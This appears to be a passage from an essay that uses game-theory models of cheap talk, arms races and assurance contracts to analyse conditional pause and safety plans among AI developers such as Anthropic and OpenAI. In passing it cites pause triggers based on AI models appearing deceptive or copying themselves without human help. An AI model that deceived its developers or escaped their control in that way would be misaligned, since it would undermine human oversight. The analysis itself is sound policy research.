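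Repeated dealings also help. Farrell and Rabin imagine two firms that have been competing for some time. One tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Suppose each firm keeps its output low until the other cheats, and then both go back to competing. If they care enough about future profits, neither gains by cheating, so the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that plans to cheat would make the same proposal, because it profits while its rival's output is low. The proposal becomes self-signalling only if a firm that cheats ends up sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

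AI developers that expect to compete over many generations of models have more to lose from publishing a false plan than developers that expect the next model to settle the race. A plan from a company near the front becomes harder to trust as the prize for winning the current round grows.

Vague language may make some messages more credible. Farrell and Rabin describe a worker who wants her employer to think she is slightly more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't handle. If the employer acted on exact claims, she would exaggerate a little, the employer would discount what she said, and she would exaggerate more. But if the employer distinguishes only a few broad levels of ability, claiming the next level up may be too big a lie to be worth telling. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out this result in 1982. The more the two sides' interests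 conflict, the less precise credible messages must be.

Something similar may apply to AI developers. A developer might want to seem a few weeks more patient than it is, but not willing to wait for years, which could provoke rivals or investors. Its rivals could then reasonably believe that it is prepared to delay, but ignore the exact number of weeks it gives. This is a partial defence of the broad wording in Anthropic's promises about its competitors. But vague wording also makes a promise easier to get out of, and the theory doesn't help us tell which purpose the wording serves.

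Any cheap talk can also fail because nobody listens. If A ignores everything B publishes, B has no reason to write anything informative, so A is right to ignore it. Economists call this a "babbling" equilibrium because neither side would want to change its choice alone. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction when the two sides' interests agree and they share a language. People usually start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Babbling is a more realistic worry among AI companies. If rivals come to see every safety framework as public relations, an honest company gains little from writing a careful one.

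### How talk can stop a race that fear started

So far A has faced a rival whose type is already fixed. In practice, each side also worries about what the other thinks of it. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that these worries can make a race certain even if almost everyone wants to avoid it, and that cheap talk can then prevent most of the damage.

In the model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that doesn't build while the other does loses *d*. Building costs a government *c*, which varies between governments and is known only to the government itself. A government that builds alone also gains a small advantage, *μ*. Even the highest possible cost is less than *d*, so every government would rather build than be the only one without the weapons. A government whose cost is below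 *μ* builds regardless of what the other does. All the others would prefer that neither built.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.4 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 5% of governments would always build. But a government that sees a 5% chance of facing one of them, and losing 10, will also build if its cost is below 0.88. That brings the share of builders to 11%. Governments with slightly higher costs now face an 11% risk, so they build too, which raises the share to 18%. As governments continue this reasoning, before anyone has built anything, the share climbs to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

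Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this chain reaction the multiplier condition. It requires *F*(*c*) × *d* to be at least *c* at every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is no higher than *c*. When the condition holds, a race is the only equilibrium, even if governments that would always build are extremely rare. An even spread of costs always meets the condition. The chain can break if low costs are rare enough, because most governments can then see that they are unlikely to meet one that wants to build.

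Now let each government announce either "Dove" or "Hawk" before it decides. The obvious arrangement is for peaceful governments to say Dove and aggressive ones to say Hawk, but Baliga and Sjöström prove that this arrangement would still end in a race. Aggressive governments don't want to give themselves away. The arrangement that works has three groups:

- **Normal** governments have the highest costs. They say Dove and hold back if the other side also says Dove.
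- **Fairly tough** governments have lower costs and care most about matching the other side. They say Hawk. If both sides say Hawk, both hold back, because each now knows that the other isn't one of the governments that always build. If only one says Hawk, both build.
- **Very tough** governments have the lowest costs. They say Dove to keep the other side from building, then build anyway.

A fairly tough government accepts more races in return for knowing what its rival will do. Normal governments risk meeting an impostor, but a fairly tough one would rather not, and it finds building against everyone too expensive. Its honesty also helps the normal governments. Once both sides have said Dove, neither can be fairly tough, and without fairly tough governments the chain reaction can't spread from the very tough governments to the normal ones. A normal government then has to fear only the very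 tough governments, and it can accept that risk if there are few enough of them.

Baliga and Sjöström's main result is that the chance of a race is close to zero when governments that would always build are rare enough. They may have to be very rare. The outcomes below come from solving their equations for the example above with different values of *μ*, which changes the share that would always build.

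| Share that would always build | Neither builds | One builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any of these shares, without talk** | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **5%, with talk** | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| **1%, with talk** | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| **1 in 800, with talk** | 85% | 11% | 4% |

Talk helps a lot in every case, but it also leads some governments to trust a rival and hold back while that rival builds. When 5% of governments are certain to build, this happens in about a quarter of encounters. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can entirely prevent it, because governments that would always build want the other side to hold back and so won't reveal themselves. Every type of government still does better on average than it would if a race were certain.

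They suggest that Hitler was an insincere dove when he signed a 1935 agreement to limit the German navy to 35% of the size of Britain's fleet. The 1963 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banning some nuclear tests may have involved sincere doves on both sides.

Talk can still fail to prevent a race. In one equilibrium, announcements carry no information and both sides ignore them. In another, talk prevents a race only about half the time, even when governments that always build are extremely rare. If both sides are known to be in a prisoner's dilemma, talk has no effect.

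The chain reaction needs uncertainty on both sides, so it can't start if everyone knows one government's true cost. In the 5% example, a government whose cost is known would hold back if that cost was above 0.88, as it is for 89% of governments. All but 5% of its possible rivals would then hold back too. Neither side would build about 85% of the time, compared with 44% when both only talk. Solid evidence of one developer's cost could therefore prevent a race more often than promises from both. But outsiders would need to know how badly that developer wants to avoid racing, which is much harder to inspect than a filter or a security system.

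The model has two players who each decide once, whereas there are more than two AI developers, and they decide again with every new AI system. It also gives each player one set of preferences, but Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that governments contain people who want different things, some of whom may try to wreck an agreement. The same is true of companies, where a safety team may write the plan and a product team may set the release date.

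### Are AI developers in a coordination problem?

In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that too many AI companies don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe the risks are serious. Others may accept a chance of destroying the world in return for a chance at the most successful business in history. He therefore thinks the common belief that every company would like to slow down and races only because the others do explains almost nothing about the situation.

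He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, partly because they could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI development, because others would take over the investment and much of the talent. He also rejects the idea that he should act as if his choice decided everyone else's, since he sees little or no connection between whether he leaves the race and whether people who think differently will.

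In terms of the first game, Karnofsky thinks many developers value racing alone at 6. Those who see little danger may even prefer both sides racing to both holding back, so reassurance about their rivals' intentions wouldn't change their choice, but evidence about the danger might. If a developer announced a delay and published the test results that prompted it, the results could change how a sceptical rival values racing, even if the promise to wait had no effect.

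Karnofsky has a personal interest in this conclusion. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic, his wife co-founded it and is its president, and he uses the argument to defend working there. But he says he would like AI development to go more slowly, all else equal. His view of what rivals want also draws on experience that few outsiders have.

The best argument against him starts with Baliga and Sjöström's chain reaction. In the example above, every government builds, although 95% of them would prefer that neither side build. An observer who saw only their behaviour could easily conclude that they all wanted an arms race. Developers' current pace is similarly weak evidence about what they would do if they trusted each other.

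The rivals' delight at Anthropic's exit doesn't show which game they are in either, because every developer is glad when a rival holds back in both the coordination problem and the social dilemma. The games differ in what the developer does next, but with several companies involved, even that can mislead. Suppose five developers have the payoffs in the first table, and each gets the benefits of restraint only if all four of its rivals hold back. For restraint to be worthwhile, a developer must think the chance of all four holding back is above two-thirds. If the rivals decide independently, each must be more than 90% likely to hold back. If one rival withdraws for good, the developer still needs about 87% confidence in each of the other three. A developer that would gladly join a general slowdown could therefore welcome Anthropic's exit and keep racing.

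Rosenstock offers some support for the contrary view. Citing a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, she describes AI development as a possible collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies can't afford better practices. But that description fits a social dilemma as well as a coordination problem, so it helps explain why good intentions may fail but is weaker evidence that reassurance would help.

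The calculation with five developers also supports Karnofsky's view. If one company close to the frontier will race whatever happens, the other four can't get the benefits of full restraint, however much they trust each other. It may be enough for him to be right about one or two companies, unless they are so far behind that the others can safely ignore them. He argues that reducing the risk to a low level will require government policy, and that high assurance of safety would require everyone to comply with the same rules. Such rules would change the payoffs, which a published plan can't do.

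Companies' statements are unlikely to resolve the dispute. A company that would slow down if others did has a reason to say so, but so does a company that hopes to race ahead while its rivals slow down. Better evidence would come from what a developer did when it had good reason to think all its serious rivals were holding back.

Karnofsky is probably right that published plans won't bring about a general halt, but his argument is weaker when applied to smaller changes. Wiblin asked whether the remaining companies might feel less pressure and slow down a little if Anthropic left. Karnofsky replied that AI progress would slow, mostly because fewer people would be working on it. He didn't rule out some easing of pressure. A company that would never stop for a year might still prefer to spend two more weeks on testing if it knew its rivals were doing the same. The payoff from racing alone could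 be 6 when a company is deciding whether to build the next generation of models, and 4 when it is deciding whether to release the current one in March or April.

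## What happens when each developer's plan depends on the others?

Suppose two developers would each accept two more weeks of testing if the other did the same, and each publishes the plan "I will delay if you do." Both developers follow their plans if they both delay, but also if neither does, because then the condition in each plan is never met. The plans rule out only the case where one delays and the other carries on. A reader of both plans therefore knows that the developers will do the same thing, but not whether they will delay.

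AI companies' public positions come close to this kind of mutual dependence. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI asked in November for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose ground to faster ones. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on acting together.

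In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, but Karnofsky believes some companies simply preferred to race, which would have led to the same result.

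### Going first

One developer can break the deadlock by delaying first. This meets the condition in its rival's plan, so the rival should delay too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an anchor tenant, whose decision to join a property development changes what everyone else expects.

In a coordination problem, if one developer delays first, rivals have reason to join without enforcement, as long as they can see the delay. With the payoffs used earlier, a rival that sees the first developer delaying gets 5 by joining it and 4 by racing. In a social dilemma, the rival races and the first developer gets nothing. A cautious first developer can limit its losses by announcing a short delay and extending it only if others join.

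Anthropic's six-week delay could serve as a first move, but because Anthropic has already decided to wait, it can't offer those six weeks to a rival in exchange for something else. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) acknowledge a similar problem in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, where countries already cutting emissions unconditionally have less left to offer.

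### Starting once enough others have signed

A plan can also be written to take effect only once enough parties have adopted it. The standard example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. A US presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and most states give all of theirs to whoever won the state. States that join the compact agree to give theirs to the winner of the national popular vote instead, but only once members together hold at least 270 electoral votes. Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* traces the idea to a 2001 article by the legal scholars Akhil Reed Amar and Vikram David Amar, in which a state would act "if and only if" enough others did.

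This avoids the circularity because each state's condition is about the laws other states have passed, which the state can check before acting. A state that joins early keeps its old system until the threshold is reached, so it never acts alone. The equivalent plan for a developer would be "I will delay once enough of you have adopted this plan."

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact protects states that sign early, because it takes effect only when its members hold 270 electoral votes, but it can't make other states sign. When Virginia joined in April 2026, about 20 years after the campaign began, the members had 222 votes, 48 short of the threshold, according to Michigan Public (2026). The compact also has an advantage that an agreement among AI developers would lack. Its members can decide the election with 270 votes whatever the remaining states do, but if four of five developers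 sign, the fifth can still build the dangerous model.

Signing needs no enforcement, but the delay that follows may. A developer that intends to race has a reason to sign if its signature persuades others to wait. The National Popular Vote compact among US states has a similar problem, since a state whose voters preferred the losing candidate would be tempted to leave after an election. Under the version in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term has no effect until a new president or vice president has qualified. Supporters argue in National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* that the compact is a binding contract, which the US Constitution bars states from breaking. This is untested because the compact has never been in force.

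Even an incomplete list of signatures can be informative. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race?* proposes that researchers conditionally pledge to walk out of AI companies, after a survey of the circumstances in which they would act. It argues that the survey would be useful even if the walkout never happened, because it would show what stops researchers from acting on their concerns.

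### Choosing the longest compatible delay

Heitzig and colleagues extend the compact's idea to actions of different sizes. Each country passes a law offering to do more if others do more, and a rule then selects the largest actions compatible with all the offers. The same rule could work for delays. Suppose developer A offers to wait six weeks if its rivals B and C each wait at least four, and B and C each offer to wait four weeks if both of their rivals wait at least four. The calculation starts from the highest offers and cuts any whose condition fails. All three conditions hold here, so A would wait six weeks and B and C would wait four each. The offers are also compatible with no delay, and that would be the outcome if no developer would start delaying before the others did.

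Now suppose C offers to wait only two weeks, on condition that the others wait at least two. A's and B's conditions fail, so neither waits, and then C doesn't either. If A and B had each also offered to wait two weeks on the same condition as C, all three would have waited two weeks. In the theory behind the proposal, two offers per country are enough to reach an outcome that no group of countries could improve on by acting separately.

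In simulations of a simple climate game, software agents that learned by trial and error did much better with the mechanism than without negotiation, but fell short of the theoretical result. Tests in a fuller model of the climate and economy were inconclusive. The simulations assumed that everyone complied, and Heitzig and colleagues concede that weakly binding laws might need monitoring and sanctions.

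Developers that publish revocable plans could still use the calculation. Anyone could calculate and publish the longest compatible delays, which would give each developer an outcome to expect from the others. That might be enough in a coordination problem, but in a social dilemma each developer would still want to end its delay early.

### Paying developers to sign

A threshold can fail because nobody expects the others to sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this with a town that must build a dike before a flood. Each resident gets 900 if everyone helps, and 950 if he stays home while the others build. If work begins once enough people turn up, he still does better by staying home. If work begins only when everyone agrees, he can't free-ride, but a resident who expects a neighbour to refuse has no reason to agree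 either.

The mayor's offer is an assurance contract, in which pledges take effect only if enough people make them. Tabarrok improves on this by paying the people who signed if too few others do. Suppose a sponsor promises a developer 0.5 if it signs and its only rival doesn't. Signing then brings the developer 5 instead of 2 if the rival signs, and 2.5 instead of 2 if the rival refuses. The developer should therefore sign whatever it expects the rival to do, and if both sign, the sponsor pays nothing.

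This would work even in a social dilemma, because a developer that has signed can't race alone. But the contract has to bind everyone who signs. Otherwise, developers would all sign for the bonus, and nobody could tell from their signatures who meant to wait. A developer that would rather everyone raced won't sign, and the sponsor must then pay the others. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the supply of public goods, but a sponsor would need far more money to influence AI companies.

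Enforcement also creates a legal problem. Felstead explains that American antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to restrict output with great suspicion. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause might be illegal whatever its justification, and the risk from separate contracts with a shared auditor is somewhere in between. The commitments and penalties that would enforce a pause would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed, which is an argument for non-binding plans.

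Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by tying their plans to the same event instead of to one another. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify the others, which would then pause related work too. Nobody has to guess who will move first, but the others must trust the developer to report the failure, and a rival may still gain by not pausing.

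### Getting evidence about every rival

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that all the relevant ones are careful. Suppose five developers make this promise and all have strong safeguards, but each has only an 80% chance of being able to prove it, independently of the others. Each developer needs proof from its four rivals, and the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

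The chance that all five developers delay together depends on who can see the proof of each one's safeguards. If the proof is public, all five conditions hold 33% of the time. Another 41% of the time, exactly one developer can't prove its safeguards. Its four rivals' conditions then fail, so only its own promise to delay applies. In the remaining 26% of cases, no promise applies. If each developer must instead investigate each rival separately, all 20 independent checks succeed only about 1% of the time.

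These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each developer's ability to prove its safeguards is independent of the others'. If one auditor can inspect every developer, they may all be able to prove their safeguards or all be unable to, and the chance rises towards 80%. Developers could also settle for proof from three of their four rivals, which would raise a given developer's chance from 41% to 82%, but the fourth rival might be the careless one.

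### Matching up and matching down

Anthropic's promises about competitors can only raise its safeguards, while OpenAI's clause about careless rivals lets it lower its own. Suppose developers A, B and C have safeguards that score 6, 4 and 2 on an invented scale. If each promises to match any rival with stronger safeguards, B and C rise to 6. A and B would instead both drop to 3, one point above C, if they weakened their safeguards as far as a clause like OpenAI's might allow. C may then stay at 2, or drop to 1 to remain two points below B.

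| Safeguards of A, B and C | Everyone matches up | A and B match down, C stays put | A and B match down, C undercuts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 |
| **Round 1** | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 1 |
| **Round 2** | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| **Round 3** | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |

Matching up stops after one round and resumes only if someone invents a better protection, so it can make the industry no safer than its best member. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of setting an example and relying on market pressure to spread it. He considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and says its example also encourages others to race to build superintelligence. Protections that take a lot of effort may not spread at all, because Anthropic promises to copy a rival's better protection only if it can do so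 with similar or less effort.

Matching down does the most damage when the developer with the weakest safeguards also reacts to the others. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's keeps A and B ahead of C, but it can't stop C from weakening its own. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. If it judged each round separately, several small increases could each pass and add up to a large one. Measuring every change against the level of risk before the first relaxation would prevent this.

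Downward clauses may also come into play more often, because a careless release is easier to see than a company's best safeguards.

### What makes a plan usable

According to Anthropic's essay, which Felstead quotes, a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." A competitor relying on a plan also needs to know when its author will act and how much warning the author will give before changing the plan. The compact does better on these points than Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors. The compact's deadline comes from National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*.

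| | National Popular Vote compact | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | States with 270 electoral votes have passed the law | Strong evidence that all relevant competitors can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| **Action** | Give the state's electoral votes to the national winner | Match or exceed competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| **Deadline** | 20 July of an election year | None |
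| **Notice of changes** | Governors must notify one another, and late withdrawals don't affect the current election | Anthropic publishes a new policy by the day it takes effect |
| **Outside checking** | Anyone can read the states' laws | Reviewers assess Anthropic's Risk Reports, but Anthropic judges its competitors |

Same-day notice is a particular problem for a rival that has postponed its own training run because of the plan. It might not learn that Anthropic had changed course until it was too late to catch up.

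Outside checking is easier when it concerns facts. Anthropic asks reviewers to assess whether its Risk Reports contain enough information and sound reasoning, and lets them publish their disagreements. About once a year it also commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were good. An auditor could confirm that a company has not started a training run, and would not need to decide whether the model would be safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators could do this check.

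A more usable plan might read: "If two named competitors adopt this plan by 1 March, we will not start training our next model before 1 May. An auditor will report each month whether any of us has started. We will give 30 days' notice of any change." The companies could still withdraw, but each would know what the others intended and have time to respond if one of them changed its plan. Lawyers might worry that three identical plans look like an agreement.

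### Do precise plans age badly?

Anthropic's policy is good evidence that they can. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed often and fixed ones might miss new dangers. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Under the original policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic later decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't justify those safeguards, and such abilities now trigger only further tests and faster preparation. It revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

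*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson from old triggers. It imagines a plan from 2020 that would have required a pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have since met or nearly met every condition. It concludes that companies should now do what they would have promised then. But the plan was written in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of what careful developers would have promised in 2020. Still, outsiders do have trouble telling whether a company has corrected a bad trigger or abandoned an inconvenient one.

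The best way to keep a precise plan from going out of date is to have it cover only the near future and then expire. A plan for the next training run doesn't have to predict which tests will matter in five years, and a condition based on a start date stays useful longer than one based on a test score. Some revision is also to be expected, since Karnofsky, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, presented if-then commitments partly as a way to try out rules before governments adopt them. If a developer gives notice of each change and explains it, others can judge whether it was a correction.

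Becoming outdated is a bigger problem for commitments that nobody can undo than for plans that developers can revoke. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that rigid commitments can lock in mistakes, and they recommend research into commitments that parties can renegotiate fairly and openly. They are writing about AI agents, but the concern applies to companies too. Revocable plans largely avoid it.

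Another remedy, from Heitzig and colleagues, is to replace a single threshold with a sliding scale. A developer might offer one week of delay for every two weeks its rivals wait on average. If a rival's circumstances changed and it cut its own delay, nobody would have to rewrite a plan, but the other developers' delays would get shorter too.

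## Can knowing rivals' plans make a race more dangerous?

A plan with a clear trigger, a date and a notice period gives rivals more information than a vague one. That information helps if they want to hold back together, but if they are racing for a large prize, it can also lead them to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen in a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

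### How teams trade safety for speed

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

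A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). A large *μ* makes cutting corners less useful, because doing so adds at most one point to a team's score.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own level. The table gives their results for two teams, where Δ is the leading team's advantage in capability. Safety is capped at 1, even where the formula gives a higher value.

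| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1, *μ* = 3 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, not even its own** | *μ*/(2*e*) | 0% | 0% |
| **Only its own capability** | *c*/(1 + *e*) | 15% | 56% |
| **Both teams' capabilities** | Δ/*e* | 30% | 42% |

When *e* is 1 and *μ* is 3, a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. If it lowers its safety from 100% to 99%, its chance of winning rises by a third of a percentage point, but it also adds a percentage point of risk in the half of races it would have won anyway. This added risk outweighs the gain, so both teams take full precautions.

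A team that knows only its own capability takes full precautions if that capability is at least 2, because it is likely to win anyway. A disaster is therefore possible only if both teams are below 2, which is the case in 44% of races. The average chance of disaster in those races is a third.

When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4. If it chooses a safety level of 0.7, the other team can overtake it with a level just under 0.3, and would rather do that than lose. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.4, because its rival would then have to abandon all precautions to win. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader has to reduce safety whenever its lead is below 1, which happens in 56% of races.

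The difference grows as capability becomes more important. If *μ* is 10, the chance of disaster is about 1% when teams know only their own capabilities and 10% when they also know each other's. Two teams are much more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. But the last column of the table shows that public information can be safer if enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot.

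### What changes when luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption, and the comparison between public and private information can reverse. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

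where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%, as in the earlier model.

Luck reduces the danger most in close races, which is also where public information is most dangerous. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. Solving the model for this case gives both a safety level of 2/*m*, or full safety if *m* is 2 or less. The chance of disaster is 90% if *m* is 20 but 50% if *m* is 4, because luck matters more at the lower value and cutting a corner does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

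In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was lower. At low values of *m*, the benefit of discovering that one state is far ahead outweighed the danger of discovering that the two are close. States that didn't know even their own capabilities were always at least as safe as those that did.

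Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress by launching the Sputnik satellite, the United States sped up its own satellite programme. Information about a rival could plausibly slow a race or speed it up, but a few chosen cases aren't enough to establish which is more common.

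Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one and its developers know what further effort will achieve. That describes much of today's AI development, which is a reason to worry about publishing exact capabilities. But both models end when one competitor wins, whereas AI developers release new systems repeatedly, so finishing one a few weeks earlier may not give a developer a permanent lead.

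### From capabilities to intentions

In both models, competitors know what their rivals want, and the only information they may lack is about capabilities. A conditional plan mostly reveals intentions, so the results don't directly apply to it. But the first model can show what might happen if a rival learned how careful a developer intended to be.

Suppose developer B is ahead of developer A by 0.5 and will take full precautions whether or not it publishes its plan. Enmity is 1, and A also takes full precautions unless it thinks cutting them would win the race. If B publishes and A believes the plan, A can win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster about 50%. Whether silence would have been safer depends on what A would have expected without the plan.

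| Safety level A expected from B | If B keeps its plan private | If B publishes its plan |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | A thinks it can't win and takes full precautions; B wins safely | A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster |
| **0.6** | A cuts its safety to just under 0.1 and wins, with a 90% chance of disaster | A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster |

In the first row, A learns from B's plan that B will be cautious and exploits this, which makes a safe race dangerous. In the second row, B loses either way, but A cuts fewer corners once it knows how careful B will be. Publishing a cautious plan therefore does the most harm when a rival had thought the race was already lost.

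When a developer announces a delay, some of the danger comes from the delay itself. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when competitors are only moderately adversarial, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Even an unannounced delay gives it time to catch up. If the delay is announced, the competitor behind also learns that a final push might succeed.

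Publishing a plan to race can also be dangerous because it can lead a rival to take fewer precautions. Suppose A and B are equally capable and B will choose a safety level of 0.2. A expected B to choose 0.9 and would have chosen just under that, but after reading B's plan, A chooses just under 0.2. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, the risk is about 80% whether or not B publishes its plan. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests add to the risk. If both sides' precautions count equally, publishing the plan raises the chance of disaster from about 45% to 80%. B could then revise its plan to undercut A, and the two could keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions.

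Plans can also reveal capabilities. If Anthropic announced a delay under the promise that applies when it is in the lead, rivals would learn that it had or would soon have a highly capable model, and that it believed they were well behind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a similar problem for governments. They consider how the United States could reassure adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to tighten oversight of secret weapons programmes, but adversaries might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were coming, which would speed up the competition.

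Patell and Guest also warn that the ability to make commitments could help adversaries coerce the United States into particular ones. A state that can't bind itself has little to offer in response. Similarly, if a company could make a binding promise about when it would train its next model, a government or a major investor could press it to promise never to delay without permission. Revocable plans offer some protection because the company could drop the promise once the pressure eased, but that also makes its plans less reassuring to rivals.

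Backing an announcement of restraint with an upfront sacrifice may not solve the problem either. Patell and Guest argue that if powerful AI brought overwhelming dominance, an aggressive state would have more to gain than a restrained one from appearing harmless until it achieved that dominance. It would therefore make any upfront sacrifice that a restrained state would make. For AI developers, this suggests that expensive safety work becomes weaker evidence of future restraint as the benefits of winning grow.

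### When someone outside the race wants a conflict

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, rivals' announcements could prevent an arms race, but the model included no one who wanted to start one. Their 2012 paper, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, adds a provocateur who wants government A to arm and government B not to. The governments make no announcements, but the provocateur, who knows how reluctant A is to arm, makes a public statement before they decide. His statement can make conflict more likely even though everyone knows what he wants.

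Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A government that arms alone gains 1, and one that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses 6. Without the provocateur, a government arms only if its cost is 2 or less, so neither side arms in 64% of encounters.

With the provocateur present, A arms regardless of what the provocateur says if its cost of arming is below about 2.2, and never arms if its cost is above 4. Between those values, A arms only if it expects B to arm. The provocateur makes a hostile statement only when A's cost is in this middle range. B infers from the statement that A is about to arm, so B arms too unless its own cost is above 6. This gives A good reason to arm, and both governments act on a fear that the statement created.

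The provocateur's silence also does harm. If B hears nothing, it knows that A isn't in the middle group, whose members would have held back if there were no provocateur. Ruling out that group raises the chance that A will arm from 20% to 26%, so B becomes slightly more willing to arm.

| | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the provocateur** | 64% | 32% | 4% |
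| **With the provocateur** | 46% | 38% | 16% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that governments of every type are worse off when the provocateur influences them. The governments could try to agree to ignore him, but Aumann's objection applies here too, so a government's proposal to do this says little about whether it will. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak and lose office. A peacemaker can't undo the harm by talking, because everyone knows he would make the same calming statement about any government, so it carries no information.

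If aggression by one side makes the other back down, the peacemaker does have influence, but his message makes A more peaceful and B more aggressive. The effect of his message therefore depends on how the two sides respond to aggression. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström find that aggression provokes aggression when conflict would do them little harm and moving first brings a large advantage.

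In the AI industry, an investor or politician who wanted faster development could provoke rivals by claiming that a cautious company was about to speed up. To be believed, the claim would have to come from someone who could plausibly know. If the company had already published a start date for training and let an auditor confirm that training hadn't begun, its rivals could check the claim. A vague statement of good intentions would be much less useful for this.

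### Does refusing to pause alone make a developer the first to defect?

Anthropic's 2026 policy moved away from the company's implied promise to pause even if others did not. One objection is that this marks Anthropic as the first to defect and so encourages others to race.

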